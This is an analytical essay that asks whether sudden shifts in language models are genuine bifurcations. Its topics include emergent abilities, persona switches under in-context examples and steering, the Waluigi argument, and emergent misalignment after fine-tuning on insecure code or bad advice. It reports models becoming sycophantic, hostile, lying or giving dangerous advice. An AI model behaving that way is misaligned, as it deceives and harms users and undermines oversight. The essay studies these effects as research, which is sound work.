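When the small addition networks are trained only once per size, much of the jump in the curve comes from chance, which determines which of two training outcomes each network reaches. Changing the metric does not help here, because each network either succeeds or fails on the longer problems. A forecast for a larger network should include both the probability that training succeeds and the expected accuracy if it does.

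The first appearance of successful runs is the best candidate for a real threshold. The bend that Du and colleagues found on MMLU is a weaker candidate, because it may mark when models learn to use the answer format. Deciding between these readings would take many training runs with different seeds, evaluated near a loss of 2.2, and a test that measures knowledge without requiring the model to answer with a letter.

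In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) propose looking inside the models instead. They write that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence, and that the most convincing evidence would be a compact internal mechanism that tracks an ability and changes the behavior when researchers intervene on it. They say researchers have such evidence for only a handful of abilities, and most of the 137 that Wei cataloged remain untested. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, also thinks the dispute over metrics and loss thresholds misses what emergence is. Finding an internal mechanism would help rule out a metric artifact, but it would not establish a bifurcation, because a mechanism can also develop gradually.

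### Why two clusters of models do not make one model bistable

Suppose that 200 separate systems follow dx/dt = c − x, with c = −1 in half of them and c = +1 in the rest. Their final states are bimodal, with tight clusters at −1 and +1, but no system is bistable because each has only one attractor, at its own value of c. If a system at +1 is pushed to −1, it returns to +1.

A trained network could be bistable, meaning that it has two attractors with the same weights and settings. Comparing a network that adds 40-digit numbers correctly with one that fails does not show this, because the two have different weights and are therefore different systems.

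Here, training is the system that may be bistable. If it has two attractors for a given network size, data mixture and learning-rate schedule, the random seed can determine which one a run reaches. For instance, the seed sets the order of the examples, which acts like noise and might move the weights across a basin boundary.

Even so, two clusters of final weights do not prove that training has two attractors. Zhao and colleagues trained the addition networks until they had converged on the kind of problem they were learning, but performance on longer problems may still have been changing. The learning rate also fell over the course of each run, which slows the weights even when they are not near an attractor. Some failed runs might therefore have succeeded with more training at a constant learning rate.

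The Qwen results at different data mixtures come closest to a test for a bifurcation, because the mixture, unlike model size, is a control parameter of one training system. As the share of MMLU questions rose, the smaller model's runs went from mostly failing to forming two clusters, and then to a single successful cluster. The earlier example equation, dx/dt = λ + x − x³, behaves similarly as λ rises, with two attractors only between −0.385 and 0.385. But training could also have two attractors at every mixture tested, with the mixture changing only the chance of reaching each one. Even if none of 80 runs fails, the true failure rate could be as high as 3.7%. A more direct test would continue training a model from the failing cluster while slowly raising the share of MMLU questions, and check whether the failing behavior loses stability at a particular value.

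## Sudden persona switches within a conversation

A model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so a chatbot that turns from helpful to hostile partway through is a single system. It could be bistable, or it could go through a *steep crossover*, with only one settled persona for each set of conditions. This system has a steep crossover:

dx/dt = 1/(1 + e^(−50λ)) − x

As λ rises from −0.05 to 0.05, the settled value of x rises from 0.08 to 0.92. If λ falls again slowly, x retraces the same curve. In the bistable example, dx/dt = λ + x − x³, the state instead jumps up at λ = 0.385 and does not drop back until λ falls to −0.385, which is hysteresis.

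### A formula for persona switches

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula for how strongly a model expresses a persona, given the number N of examples of the persona in the context and the strength m of a steering vector. The paper treats the model as if it assigned a probability, called a belief, to the persona as opposed to everything else. By Bayes' rule, the log odds of the persona equal their value before any examples, b, plus the evidence from the examples.

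Earlier studies found that each additional example adds less evidence, with the nth contributing about A/n^α. Adding up the contributions of N examples gives AN^(1−α)/(1−α), or γN^(1−α) for short. If each example counted equally, the evidence would instead grow in proportion to N.

For steering, Bigelow and colleagues assume that the log odds depend linearly on the model's internal vector. Adding m times a fixed direction then shifts the log odds by the same amount, a·m, whatever the context contains. The complete formula is

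log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

and the probability of an answer that fits the persona is p = 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)). When a·m + b is negative, this probability reaches 50% at

N* = (−(a·m + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

With the invented constants a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5, the formula gives:

| Examples in the context | Probability without steering | Probability at m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
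| 4 | 4.7% | 27% |
| 16 | 50% | 88% |
| 36 | 95% | 99% |

The first few examples appear to have almost no effect, although each adds more to the log odds than any later one. Steering moves the switching point from 16 examples to about 7.

### How well the formula predicts answers

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights. They used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each built around one persona: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, or the belief that life has no meaning. "Yes" fits the persona for half of the questions and "no" for the other half, so a model that always gives the same answer does not count as adopting the persona.

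They placed up to 128 answered examples before a new question and measured the probability of the answer that fits the persona. For each persona, they combined 25 context lengths with 29 steering strengths and averaged over 100 random sequences of examples. They fitted the four constants to these 725 averages. To test the predictions, they repeatedly left out two or three neighboring steering strengths, fitted the constants to the rest, and predicted the missing values. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98, averaged over the five personas. For the switching points N*, it was 0.97.

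The results were similar for other models. Qwen-2.5-7B had a correlation of 0.98, and 0.91 for its switching points. Gemma-2-9B had 0.97 for both. Llama-3.1-70B also reached 0.98, but it took on the personas after only a few examples. The formula was less accurate for traits that the model expresses readily without examples, where the correlation was 0.87.

These are good predictions for a formula with four constants, but the test was fairly easy. Most of the held-out steering strengths lay between strengths used in the fit, often only a few tenths away. The test held out no context lengths, so it does not show that a formula fitted to short contexts can predict behavior in long ones. The fit also does not establish that the model performs Bayesian inference, because any process in which examples and steering add up in the log odds would produce the same curve.

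The formula also fails under strong steering. The answers approach a 50:50 split, even after many examples, when steering is outside a range of about −3 to 3 for the first three personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. In another model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

The assumption of a fixed steering direction may fail in longer conversations. When Bigelow and colleagues recomputed the steering vector with examples already in the context, its direction changed markedly after the first example. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports larger such changes in larger models. Representations changed little in the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 but noticeably in the 12-billion-parameter version.

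### Why the "phases" need no bifurcation

Bigelow and colleagues divide their plots into two "phases", one where the persona dominates and one where it does not, separated by the line where p = 50%. No attractor appears or vanishes there, because the formula gives exactly one probability for each combination of m and N. With the constants above and no steering, the probability is 45% at 15 examples and 55% at 17. Always picking the more probable answer, as on a multiple-choice test, turns this small change into a complete switch.

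The experiment also cannot show hysteresis. The researchers wrote the context afresh for each measurement, so N was a control parameter and no state carried over between measurements. Removing examples would therefore take the probability back along the same curve.

The smooth averages are weak evidence of how sharply a single conversation switches. If each of the 100 sequences switched abruptly but at a different number of examples, their average would still rise gradually. Even with such abrupt switches, each fixed context would have only one answer probability.

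### When the model's own replies become evidence

In an ordinary conversation, the model's replies become part of its context, so a reply that fits a persona may make the next reply more likely to fit it too. This feedback can create a second stable state.

To see how, suppose that a share p of the replies in the context fit the persona and the rest count equally against it. The net evidence is then proportional to p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. If the model has no initial preference and k is the strength of the evidence, the share among the next replies is

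new p = 1/(1 + exp(−k(2p − 1)))

This is an illustration, not a model fitted to data. Bigelow and colleagues tested only contexts in which every example matched the persona, so their results do not show how mixed evidence combines.

A share of 0.5 stays at 0.5 for any k. Each step multiplies a small deviation from 0.5 by about k/2, so small deviations shrink if k is below 2 and grow if k is above 2. For k up to 2, 0.5 is the only settled value. Above 2, there are two stable values, one on each side of 0.5. They are 0.25 and 0.75 at k = 2.2, and about 0.07 and 0.93 at k = 3. After nine steps at k = 3, a share that started at 0.45 is below 0.08, and one that started at 0.55 is above 0.92.

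We can also add a constant push h, from steering or an initial preference:

new p = 1/(1 + exp(−h − k(2p − 1)))

At k = 3, two stable shares exist when h is between −0.415 and 0.415. As h rises slowly through this range, the lower stable share climbs to 0.21, then disappears in a fold, and the share jumps to 0.96. When h falls again, the share stays high until h reaches −0.415.

Feedback can also make a switch abrupt without creating a second state. For k below 2, the settled share at h = 0 changes by 1/(4 − 2k) per unit of h. This slope is 0.25 without feedback and ten times as steep, 2.5, at k = 1.8. The change is still a crossover, so an abrupt switch is not enough to tell whether the conversation is bistable.

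If each reply counted as much as a supplied example, k would equal γN^(1−α) and h would equal a·m + b. With the earlier constants and no steering, h is −6, and a second stable state appears only once the context holds 44 replies. A persona that the model strongly disfavors would therefore persist only if the context held many replies. In a real chat, random token choices could still eventually end such a state.

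### How strong the feedback is in real conversations

Several recent studies are relevant to the size of k, although none measures it. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) measured how strongly a behavior carries over from one turn to the next. Carryover was strongest for refusals and weakest for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). It disappeared when the conversation was incoherent. Earlier turns therefore influence later ones, but this alone is compatible with any k above zero.

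*Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) reports that repeating an answer in the context had only a limited effect, and that for some questions no number of repetitions changed the model's prediction. This limits the scope of the belief formula, in which evidence grows without bound and any persona eventually becomes dominant. If a model's replies act like such repetitions, k would level off as the conversation grows, possibly before a second state appears. However, varied examples may have more effect than a repeated claim.

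#### Persistence without a second state

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) reports what looks like hysteresis. A simulated user insisted on a wrong answer more and more forcefully, then withdrew the claim or asked the model to ignore it. Shnaidman tested seven open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, on 500 questions from each of two benchmarks. After the request to ignore the claim, Mistral-7B's probability of the wrong answer on the harder benchmark was still 66 percentage points above normal.

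Retractions, stronger instructions and requests to check the answer restored normal behavior in only 2 or 3 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark, while removing the entire disputed exchange restored it in all 14. In five combinations with especially persistent errors, behavior improved as more of the exchange was removed, but it returned fully to normal only after all of it was gone.

Shnaidman calls the remaining error "sycophancy hysteresis", where sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user. But the user's claims were still in the context, like the inserted passage in Kaplanski's full-history loops, so the error can be explained without a second state. Adding trusted evidence while keeping the exchange in the context raised accuracy from 37% to 93%, as we would expect if opposing pieces of evidence add together.

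The experiment does not rule out bistability either, because deleting a whole exchange also deletes any replies the model gave in it. In a self-sustaining loop, those replies would be the state that sustains it. A more informative test would delete the user's claims, keep the model's replies, and continue the conversation.

A measured hysteresis loop can also come from delay. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) gave an agent a variable for its emotional state and measured the area between the paths of decline and recovery. The area was zero without a persistent state, 4.36 with a simple one, and 21.19 with one that had strong inertia. A loop caused by delay shrinks toward zero as the input changes more slowly, but the loop in a bistable system stays open unless the input changes slowly enough for noise to cause a switch.

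#### Gradual drift and common endpoints

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked a model's movement along an internal direction associated with its default assistant persona. GPT-5 played the user in 100 conversations with Qwen 3 32B in each subject area. On average, Qwen moved farthest from the assistant persona in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and only slightly in those about coding and writing. But 100 gradual drifts and 100 abrupt switches at different turns could produce the same averages.

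Internal measurements of single texts show smoother changes. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked a model to rate how happy, sad or frightening a story was after each sentence. The ratings followed smooth paths through a low-dimensional space, though evidence accumulated much less regularly than with repeated examples. Because the stories were already written, the model's ratings could not affect what came next, so the experiment did not test feedback.

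Ko and Geiping cite a case that does involve feedback. Anthropic reported in 2025 that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other, over 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy replies in a slightly more positive tone than the other's. In the illustrative map, a small deviation grows in this way when k is above 2. But if nearly all conversations end the same way, there may be only one attractor, with no alternative persona to switch to.

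### A formula for good output turning bad

In *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2025) calculate when a model's output turns from good to bad partway through a response. They start from a single attention head and represent every word as a vector. At each step, the head averages the vectors in the text so far into a context vector, giving more weight to those that resemble the latest one. The next word is the candidate whose vector has the largest dot product with the context vector.

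Let G stand for good output and B for bad. If the prompt favors G, the head produces G repeatedly, and each repetition pulls the context vector closer to G. This eventually helps B if B·G is larger than G·G, because B then matches a context full of G better than G itself does. In Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, the number of good outputs before the change is

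n* = Σ(P_i·G − P_i·B)e^(P_i·G) / [(G·B − G·G)e^(G·G)]

rounded up, where the vectors P_i represent the prompt. This leaves out a scaling factor in the exponents and uses the letters of the 2025 paper. The numerator measures how strongly the prompt favors good output, and the denominator how much each further G erodes this advantage. Polite words should hardly affect n*, according to the 2025 paper, because their vectors are nearly at right angles to both G and B.

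The paper's two-dimensional illustration shows that the underlying change is gradual. It uses G = (0.8, 0), B = (0.9, 0.5), and a prompt with two copies each of (0.4, −0.3) and (−0.2, −0.2). The formula gives 3.3, so the output changes after four G's. G's lead over B in the dot products starts at 0.114 and falls to 0.056, 0.025, 0.005 and −0.008 with each added G. The output changes completely when the lead changes sign, but only because the head always picks the top candidate. If it sampled at temperature 1, the probability of B would rise only from 47% to 50% over these steps.

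The change is therefore a smooth drift past the point where B becomes the top-ranked word. Feedback then reinforces the change, because the first B enters the text and increases B's lead to about 0.08.

Johnson and Huo call the good output "metastable" and the bad output a "stable attractor". "Stable attractor" is a reasonable term for this system. B·G can exceed G·G only if B is the longer vector, and then B·B also exceeds B·G, so B keeps repeating. But under the same condition, a run of G's has no basin, since it ends without any disturbance. It is a long transient on the way to the only attractor. Good output can sustain itself only if G·G exceeds B·G, and in that case the formula predicts no change after a run of G's.

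#### Tests on small language models

Johnson and Huo tested the 2026 formula on six models, including GPT-2. The models had 124 to 410 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and always chose the most probable token. The tests covered 18 combinations of model and prompt, not counting control prompts. In 16 of the 18, a classification based on the models' internal vectors agreed with a reading of the sentences about whether bad output occurred. Both disagreements involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat". After Johnson and Huo excluded two close calls, the formula correctly predicted whether bad output came immediately or later in 15 of 16 cases.

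A rule that always predicts immediate bad output was right in 13 of the 18 cases, so at most five could show good output that later turned bad. Even if the formula was also right in all 13, its advantage comes from only three cases. "Bad" sentences also included off-topic and degenerate text, which small models often produce when they always choose the most likely token. The results are weak evidence about timing and even weaker evidence about persona switches in modern chatbots.

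Johnson and Huo cite a study in which 53% of 1,200 ChatGPT-4o responses to risky prompts were harmful, and argue that the study's pattern fits their formula. They had no access to that model's internal vectors, so they could not calculate n* for it.

### The Waluigi argument

*The waluigi effect mega post*, a 2023 essay on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, makes the widely discussed argument that unwanted personas are attractors. It describes a chatbot's output as a weighted mixture of characters, with weights that change as the text continues. A "luigi" is sincerely polite, while a "waluigi" only pretends to be and may turn rude at any time.

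According to the essay, asking for a luigi also makes a waluigi more likely. Stories often pair heroes with opposite villains, rules tend to appear near accounts of people breaking them, and a character is easy to invert once someone has described it. The essay conjectures that waluigis are attractors, because a polite reply is compatible with both characters but a single rude reply permanently rules out the luigi.

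*thoughts on the waluigi effect*, a later forum post, separates these two claims and calls the second the "Waluigi Collapse Conjecture". The first is only that training a model toward a trait makes the opposite trait easier to elicit, which could be true even if no persona is an attractor.

#### Why the switch is not inevitable

A reader of the essay offered a counterexample. Suppose the luigi always writes A, the waluigi writes A or B with equal probability, and both are equally likely at the start. Each A doubles the odds in favor of the luigi, so after ten A's the waluigi's probability is only about 0.1%. The chance of seeing a B never exceeds 50%, however long the text becomes. The original argument left out that a long run of A's is evidence against the waluigi.

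Other readers replied that a model with a limited context loses old evidence, so the waluigi's probability never falls to zero and a B must eventually appear. This is correct, but the wait can be very long. If the context holds only the last ten letters and they are all A's, the chance that the next one is B is 1 in 2,050. With a context of 100 letters, it is about 1 in 10^30. A waluigi that writes B less often is harder to rule out, which can shorten the wait. If it writes B only 1% of the time, the average wait with a context of 100 letters is about 370 letters.

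Forgetting can also end the waluigi persona. After a B, the model with a ten-letter memory behaves like the waluigi until it writes ten A's in a row, which takes 2,046 letters on average. The two personas therefore last almost equally long. For the waluigi that slips 1% of the time, the return takes about 170 letters, so in that case the waluigi is the less durable persona.

The switch is permanent only under stronger assumptions, such as a waluigi never returning to polite behavior after revealing itself. Commenters pointed out that fictional villains sometimes reform, and that training on conversations in which an assistant recovers from small lapses could make the polite persona more stable.

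The author accepted much of this criticism, agreeing that the switch is not inevitable and that "attractor" may be the wrong word. The author still claims that a polite persona gains weight slowly and reversibly, while a rude one can take over in a single token and then persist. The switch can be sudden without a bifurcation, since one very informative reply can shift the log odds a long way, but whether the new persona persists depends on feedback.

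The essay's evidence on this point comes from published conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, turned rude and never became polite again. People tend to publish conversations that go wrong, and many of these end soon afterwards. In the example with the ten-letter memory, someone who collected short transcripts containing a switch to the waluigi would also hardly ever see a switch back, although the two are equally common in the long run.

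## Abrupt changes during training and fine-tuning

A conversation leaves a model's weights unchanged, but training alters them at every step. A sudden change between two checkpoints may therefore involve either of two bifurcations, each of which can happen without the other. In the first, the training process bifurcates, so that weights it used to return to lose their stability or vanish. In the second, the model's behavior bifurcates, so that conversations with the later checkpoint lack an attractor that conversations with the earlier one had.

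In a typical fine-tuning run, the data mix is a control parameter that changes at the first step and then stays fixed. If the old weights stop being an attractor because of this change, they do so at that first step. When behavior jumps 200 steps later, usually only the learning rate has changed since then, so the jump more likely reflects the path of the weights than a bifurcation at that moment. The step count isn't a control parameter of training, because it only records how long the weights have been moving. It acts as one only for conversations, since each checkpoint defines a new conversational system.

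### A fast stretch of an ordinary path

Several of the experiments below use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns an addition to them. The addition is the product of two small matrices, and in a rank-1 version these are a single column and a single row of numbers. A caricature with one number in each shows how training can jump. Let the addition be ab, let the best value be 1, and let the loss be (1 − ab)²/2. With small steps, gradient descent follows

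da/dt = b(1 − ab), db/dt = a(1 − ab)

LoRA software usually sets one factor to zero at the start, so this example starts with a = 0.01 and b = 0. The log odds of a harmful answer are 10ab − 8, with constants invented for illustration. The *gradient norm* below measures how steeply the loss changes with the weights.

| Time | Learned addition ab | Gradient norm | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
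| 3.0 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.04% |
| 4.2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.1% |
| 4.95 | 0.33 | 0.54 (the maximum) | 0.9% |
| 6.0 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 7.6 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 87% |

After a long quiet period, the addition grows within a narrow window, the gradient norm peaks, and behavior changes later. The loss function stays the same throughout, and the weights with ab = 1 attract the run from the start, so no attractor appears or vanishes. The delay arises because the run starts near a = b = 0, an unstable resting point. Starting even closer, at a = 0.0001, delays ab reaching 0.1 from time 4.2 to 8.8, but ab still takes 2.2 time units to rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

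Theory predicts similar delays in less simplified models. In *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (2026), simulations of a simple network show a slow search phase before learning speeds up. As the paper's theory predicts, this phase lasts much longer when the match between earlier training and the new task is near a particular value.

*Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Prakash and Dontabhaktuni, 2026) looked for such jumps in real models by measuring the models after every training step. It used small models and ten sentences whose correct next word has a near-synonym, such as "shame" and "guilt". Its score combined the model's probabilities with the similarity of the words' *embeddings*, the vectors that represent words inside the model. In some runs, most of the change in this score happened in a single step.

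They trace these jumps to the formula that turns scores into probabilities. In their example, a word competes with the equivalent of 100 others. Its probability is 1% when its score equals theirs, 7% when it leads by 2, 50% when it leads by 4.6 and 92% when it leads by 7. A steadily growing lead therefore changes the probability little at first and much more later. Sentences also jumped when the learning rate was above a threshold and drifted when it was below. This is consistent with an ordinary path, since larger steps cover the same climb in fewer steps.

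Their main control, which froze the embeddings to test whether reorganizing them caused the jumps, is less conclusive. All ten sentences still jumped in Llama-3.2-1B, but none did in SmolLM-360M, and the difference remains unexplained. The other trainable weights could still change, so the control does not rule out every bifurcation in training. For these ten sentences, the jumps are more likely to be a fast stretch of an ordinary path. Plotting the raw difference between the two words' scores at every step would confirm this if the difference passes smoothly through the jump.

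### Emergent misalignment

The best-known abrupt change during fine-tuning is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples produces a broadly harmful persona. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in contexts unrelated to code. Matched control training did not have this effect.

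How often emergent misalignment appears depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original rate was 20% on eight questions chosen because their answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Other training data can produce higher rates. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to 27%, 35% and 27% of prompts from other domains, respectively.

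These figures compare models before and after training, so they cannot show how sudden the change was. Turner and colleagues studied the timing in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They reduced the effect to a rank-1 LoRA adapter, so the learned change amounts to a single direction. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026) summarizes their finding that the model learns this direction within a narrow window of training steps and that the transition appears in both the weights and the behavior.

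Arnold and Lörch (2025) then described the change with several *order parameters*, the physics term for quantities that distinguish one phase from another. They used properties of the answers that can be stated in plain English. Truong reports that behavior changed well after the gradient norm peaked. Schreiber and Goldstein add that alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total behavioral shift and deteriorated last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked.

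The narrow window, the peak and the delay also appear in the caricature, where no attractor is lost. They are therefore weak evidence of a bifurcation, although they may be useful as warnings.

The same applies to experiments that scale the learned change up or down. Truong writes that the transition is also evident in how misalignment scales, but gives no figures. In the caricature, multiplying the finished addition by 0.5 gives 5% harmful answers, by 0.8 gives 50%, and by 1.2 gives 98%. This is a steep crossover, because each scale has only one answer probability. To find a conversational bifurcation, researchers would have to hold the scale fixed, start long conversations from both harmless and harmful openings, and see whether the two kinds remain different. They would then look for a scale at which one kind no longer persists.

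#### A search for the same transition

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, on risky financial advice and looked for these signs. Following Turner and colleagues, they measured how sharply the path of the weights turns. At each step, they calculated the cosine of the angle between two displacements, one from the current weights to the weights five steps earlier and the other to the weights five steps later. A straight path gives −1 and a complete reversal gives +1.

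This path can turn without a bifurcation. On the loss (100x² + y²)/2, which has a single minimum, gradient descent first moves mainly along x and then turns toward y. Random noise can also produce a spike when the weights barely move, because two unrelated displacements in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so their cosine is near 0. Rao and colleagues excluded very small displacements for this reason.

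They found a spike near step 200 in the first phase of training but none in the later phases, although the model's behavior changed there too. They saw no clear peak in the gradient norm, apart from one near step 200 that they consider spurious. They also write that the spike in the path did not line up with the rise in misalignment. As published, however, this comparison uses the path of a rank-1 adapter and the misalignment scores of a rank-32 adapter, which come from different training runs.

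The behavioral score could jump even if the model's behavior changed gradually. An answer counted as misaligned only if a separate judge model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. If the typical alignment score fell gradually from 40 to 20, the number of answers counted as misaligned could rise quickly. Rao and colleagues do not report the average alignment score, which would show whether this happened.

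#### How late the change comes

Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained each open model on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, with two seeds. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, the largest instruction-trained models of their families, became misaligned with both seeds. Three others became misaligned with one seed.

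In the seven runs that became misaligned, the models had on average learned 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before a statistically significant loss of alignment. In one DeepSeek run, alignment stayed near its normal level until step 8 of about 40 and then fell sharply. The checkpoints were four or five steps apart, about a tenth of the run, so a fall that looks sudden could have been gradual between checkpoints.

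The significance test may also make the onset look later than it was. Among the finished models, one difference of 1.34 points on the ten-point alignment scale was not statistically significant. A checkpoint that showed no significant difference could therefore already have shifted by about a point.

Training GPT-4o at 3% of the usual learning rate reduced misalignment by 76.5% and kept 97.7% of the task performance. We would expect this if the model acquired the coding skill before misalignment along the same training path, because smaller steps cover less of the path. The results support stopping training early as a precaution, but they do not show that either the training process or the behavior bifurcated.

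A continuous score at every step would be a better test. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* offers a candidate, which is how much more probable a model makes a fixed harmful answer than a fixed harmless one. Fine-tuning raised this score for 49 or 50 of the 50 answer pairs, depending on the training data. The pairs were selected from the outputs of the model trained on medical advice, so a timing study would need pairs chosen independently. If the score rose smoothly while the count of harmful answers jumped, the jump would be a metric artifact or a steep crossover.

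### Retraining a misaligned model

If training on a few harmless examples restores the old behavior, that is evidence against the strong claim that further training can no longer reach it. It is much weaker evidence about whether an attractor vanished under the harmful training.

In the earlier example equation, a state that has jumped up past the fold stays up when λ returns to 0 but drops back when λ falls to −0.5. Training on good advice resembles the change to −0.5 because it pushes in the opposite direction, while returning λ to 0 resembles only ending the harmful push. Such training would bring back the old behavior whether or not its attractor had vanished before.

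The speed of the return is not decisive either. In the caricature, training toward ab = 0 halves the finished addition in 0.5 time units, which cuts harmful answers from 88% to 5%. The first round of harmful training took 6 time units to reach 50%, because it had to leave the unstable point first. If the retraining lasts 5 time units, ab falls to 0.09, and a second round of harmful training then needs only 1.8 time units to reach 50%. The first round speeds up the second even though the system does not have two attractors.

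#### Forty examples and a confound

Rao and colleagues had 6,000 financial questions, each with a safe and a risky answer. They trained their model on risky advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and also ran the opposite sequence. Misalignment rose quickly in the first risky phase and dropped after about 40 safe examples. When the risky advice returned, the model stayed aligned.

The safe answers were originally much longer than the risky ones. In that setup, the same risky data led to a harmful model the first time and a harmless one the second, which looked like evidence of bistability in training. After Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the realigned model could become misaligned again. They saw similar trends with bad medical advice.

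The length control removes the main evidence for a lasting change in the model's susceptibility, but it does not show why length mattered. Perhaps the model learned to associate long answers with safe ones, which the original data would have encouraged. The paper also reports no repeat runs with different seeds, although the seed can determine which outcome a run reaches, as in the small addition networks described earlier.

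A stronger test for two training attractors would be to train one harmful and one harmless model on the same intermediate mix of advice until their scores stop changing. If the models remained different, and each returned to its own behavior after small disturbances to its weights, that would be good evidence for bistability. If they converged, the earlier difference would have been only a delay. A delay could also explain Pollanen's preference-training result.

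#### Recovery that depends on the question

A model can recover its original behavior on the usual test but not in every context. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless chat examples. The retrained models could pass the standard questions but still gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the coding data, for instance by asking for the reply as a Python string.

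The same paper also varied the mix of insecure code and harmless chats, which is a real control parameter of training. This experiment shows how far an apparent threshold depends on the prompt:

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, standard prompt | GPT-4o, code-style prompt | GPT-4.1, code-style prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% misaligned | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% misaligned | 25.0% | 43.3% |

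Since GPT-4o trained only on insecure code is broadly misaligned, someone who used the standard prompt would place a threshold between 90% and 100% insecure code. With the code-style prompt, much of the change has already happened at 20%. On some questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then declined, and this pattern held when Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares.

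The prompt does not change the weights, so the threshold on the standard test does not by itself show a bifurcation in training. For each share of insecure code, a separate model was trained from the original weights. The experiment therefore did not include a sweep in the other direction, which would start with a model trained only on insecure code and gradually add harmless chats to its training data.

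### A jump between two checkpoints of Pythia

Abrupt changes also appear in pre-training. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports one in Pythia-1.4B, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training, and interprets it as a phase transition.

The system they study is a text's passage through a model, rather than training or a conversation. They treat the text's internal representation as a state that each layer updates. The weights are the parameters, so training can in principle cause a bifurcation in this system. They describe the state with two numbers: how easily one can tell a document's internal vectors from those of other documents, and the effective number of directions in which the vectors within the document vary.

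In eight finished models, the states of 96 documents moved into one central region of this two-number map and stayed there. In most of 156 networks with random weights, they drifted away. Song and colleagues then measured three quantities during Pythia's training:

| Quantity | Up to step 256 | From step 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of deep-layer states in the central region | Almost zero, except at step 0 | The large majority |
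| Inertia, or how much of one layer's movement carries over to the next | About 0.54 | About 0 |
| Contraction rate, or how fast nearby paths approach each other | About zero | Mostly positive, with no jump |

Step 0 is an exception because 89% of the untrained network's deep-layer states lie in the central region. Song and colleagues say these states are only passing through, since they keep moving in the same direction from layer to layer.

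#### What 19 checkpoints can show

Song and colleagues used 19 checkpoints, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic axis, at steps 0, 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,000 and so on up to 143,000. The checkpoints show that the first two quantities changed substantially between steps 256 and 512, an interval covering less than 0.2% of the run, and that the change lasted. They also rule out some explanations in which the change is slow. A quantity that approached its final value exponentially from step 0 would need about 22 times as many steps to complete 90% of the change as to complete 10%, but most of the observed change happened within one doubling of the step count.

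The measured checkpoints cannot show whether the change between steps 256 and 512 took one step or all 256. The plot would look the same if the share of states in the central region had risen by an equal small amount at every step. Measuring the rest of the release's 154 checkpoints would not help, because none falls between those two steps.

The logarithmic axis also affects which changes look sudden. A change that takes 250 steps spreads over nearly two doublings if it starts at step 100, but looks like a vertical line if it starts at step 100,000. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, avoid this problem by using a linear step axis. They trained a network with 3.6 million weights on Shakespeare and report that several continuous measures of its vocabulary shifted together as it began to produce whole words. The shift is therefore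 less likely to be an artifact of the axis or of a single cutoff. But the LoRA caricature also rises suddenly on a linear axis, and several of its quantities change in the same window.

#### Two quantities that jump and one that does not

The share of states in the central region can jump even when the states move smoothly, because it depends only on which side of the boundary each state is on. Suppose the documents' positions are normally distributed around their average with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the average moves from 0.2 outside the boundary to 0.2 inside it, the share rises from 2% to 98%.

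The drop in inertia is better evidence, because it does not depend on where someone draws the boundary. Song and colleagues also reproduce the drop by averaging one inertia value for each phase, weighted by the share of states in that phase. This adds little support for two coexisting phases, because nearly all states are in one phase just before the jump and in the other just after it, so the two fitted values mostly reproduce the averages before and after. A checkpoint between those two points would test the weighted average properly.

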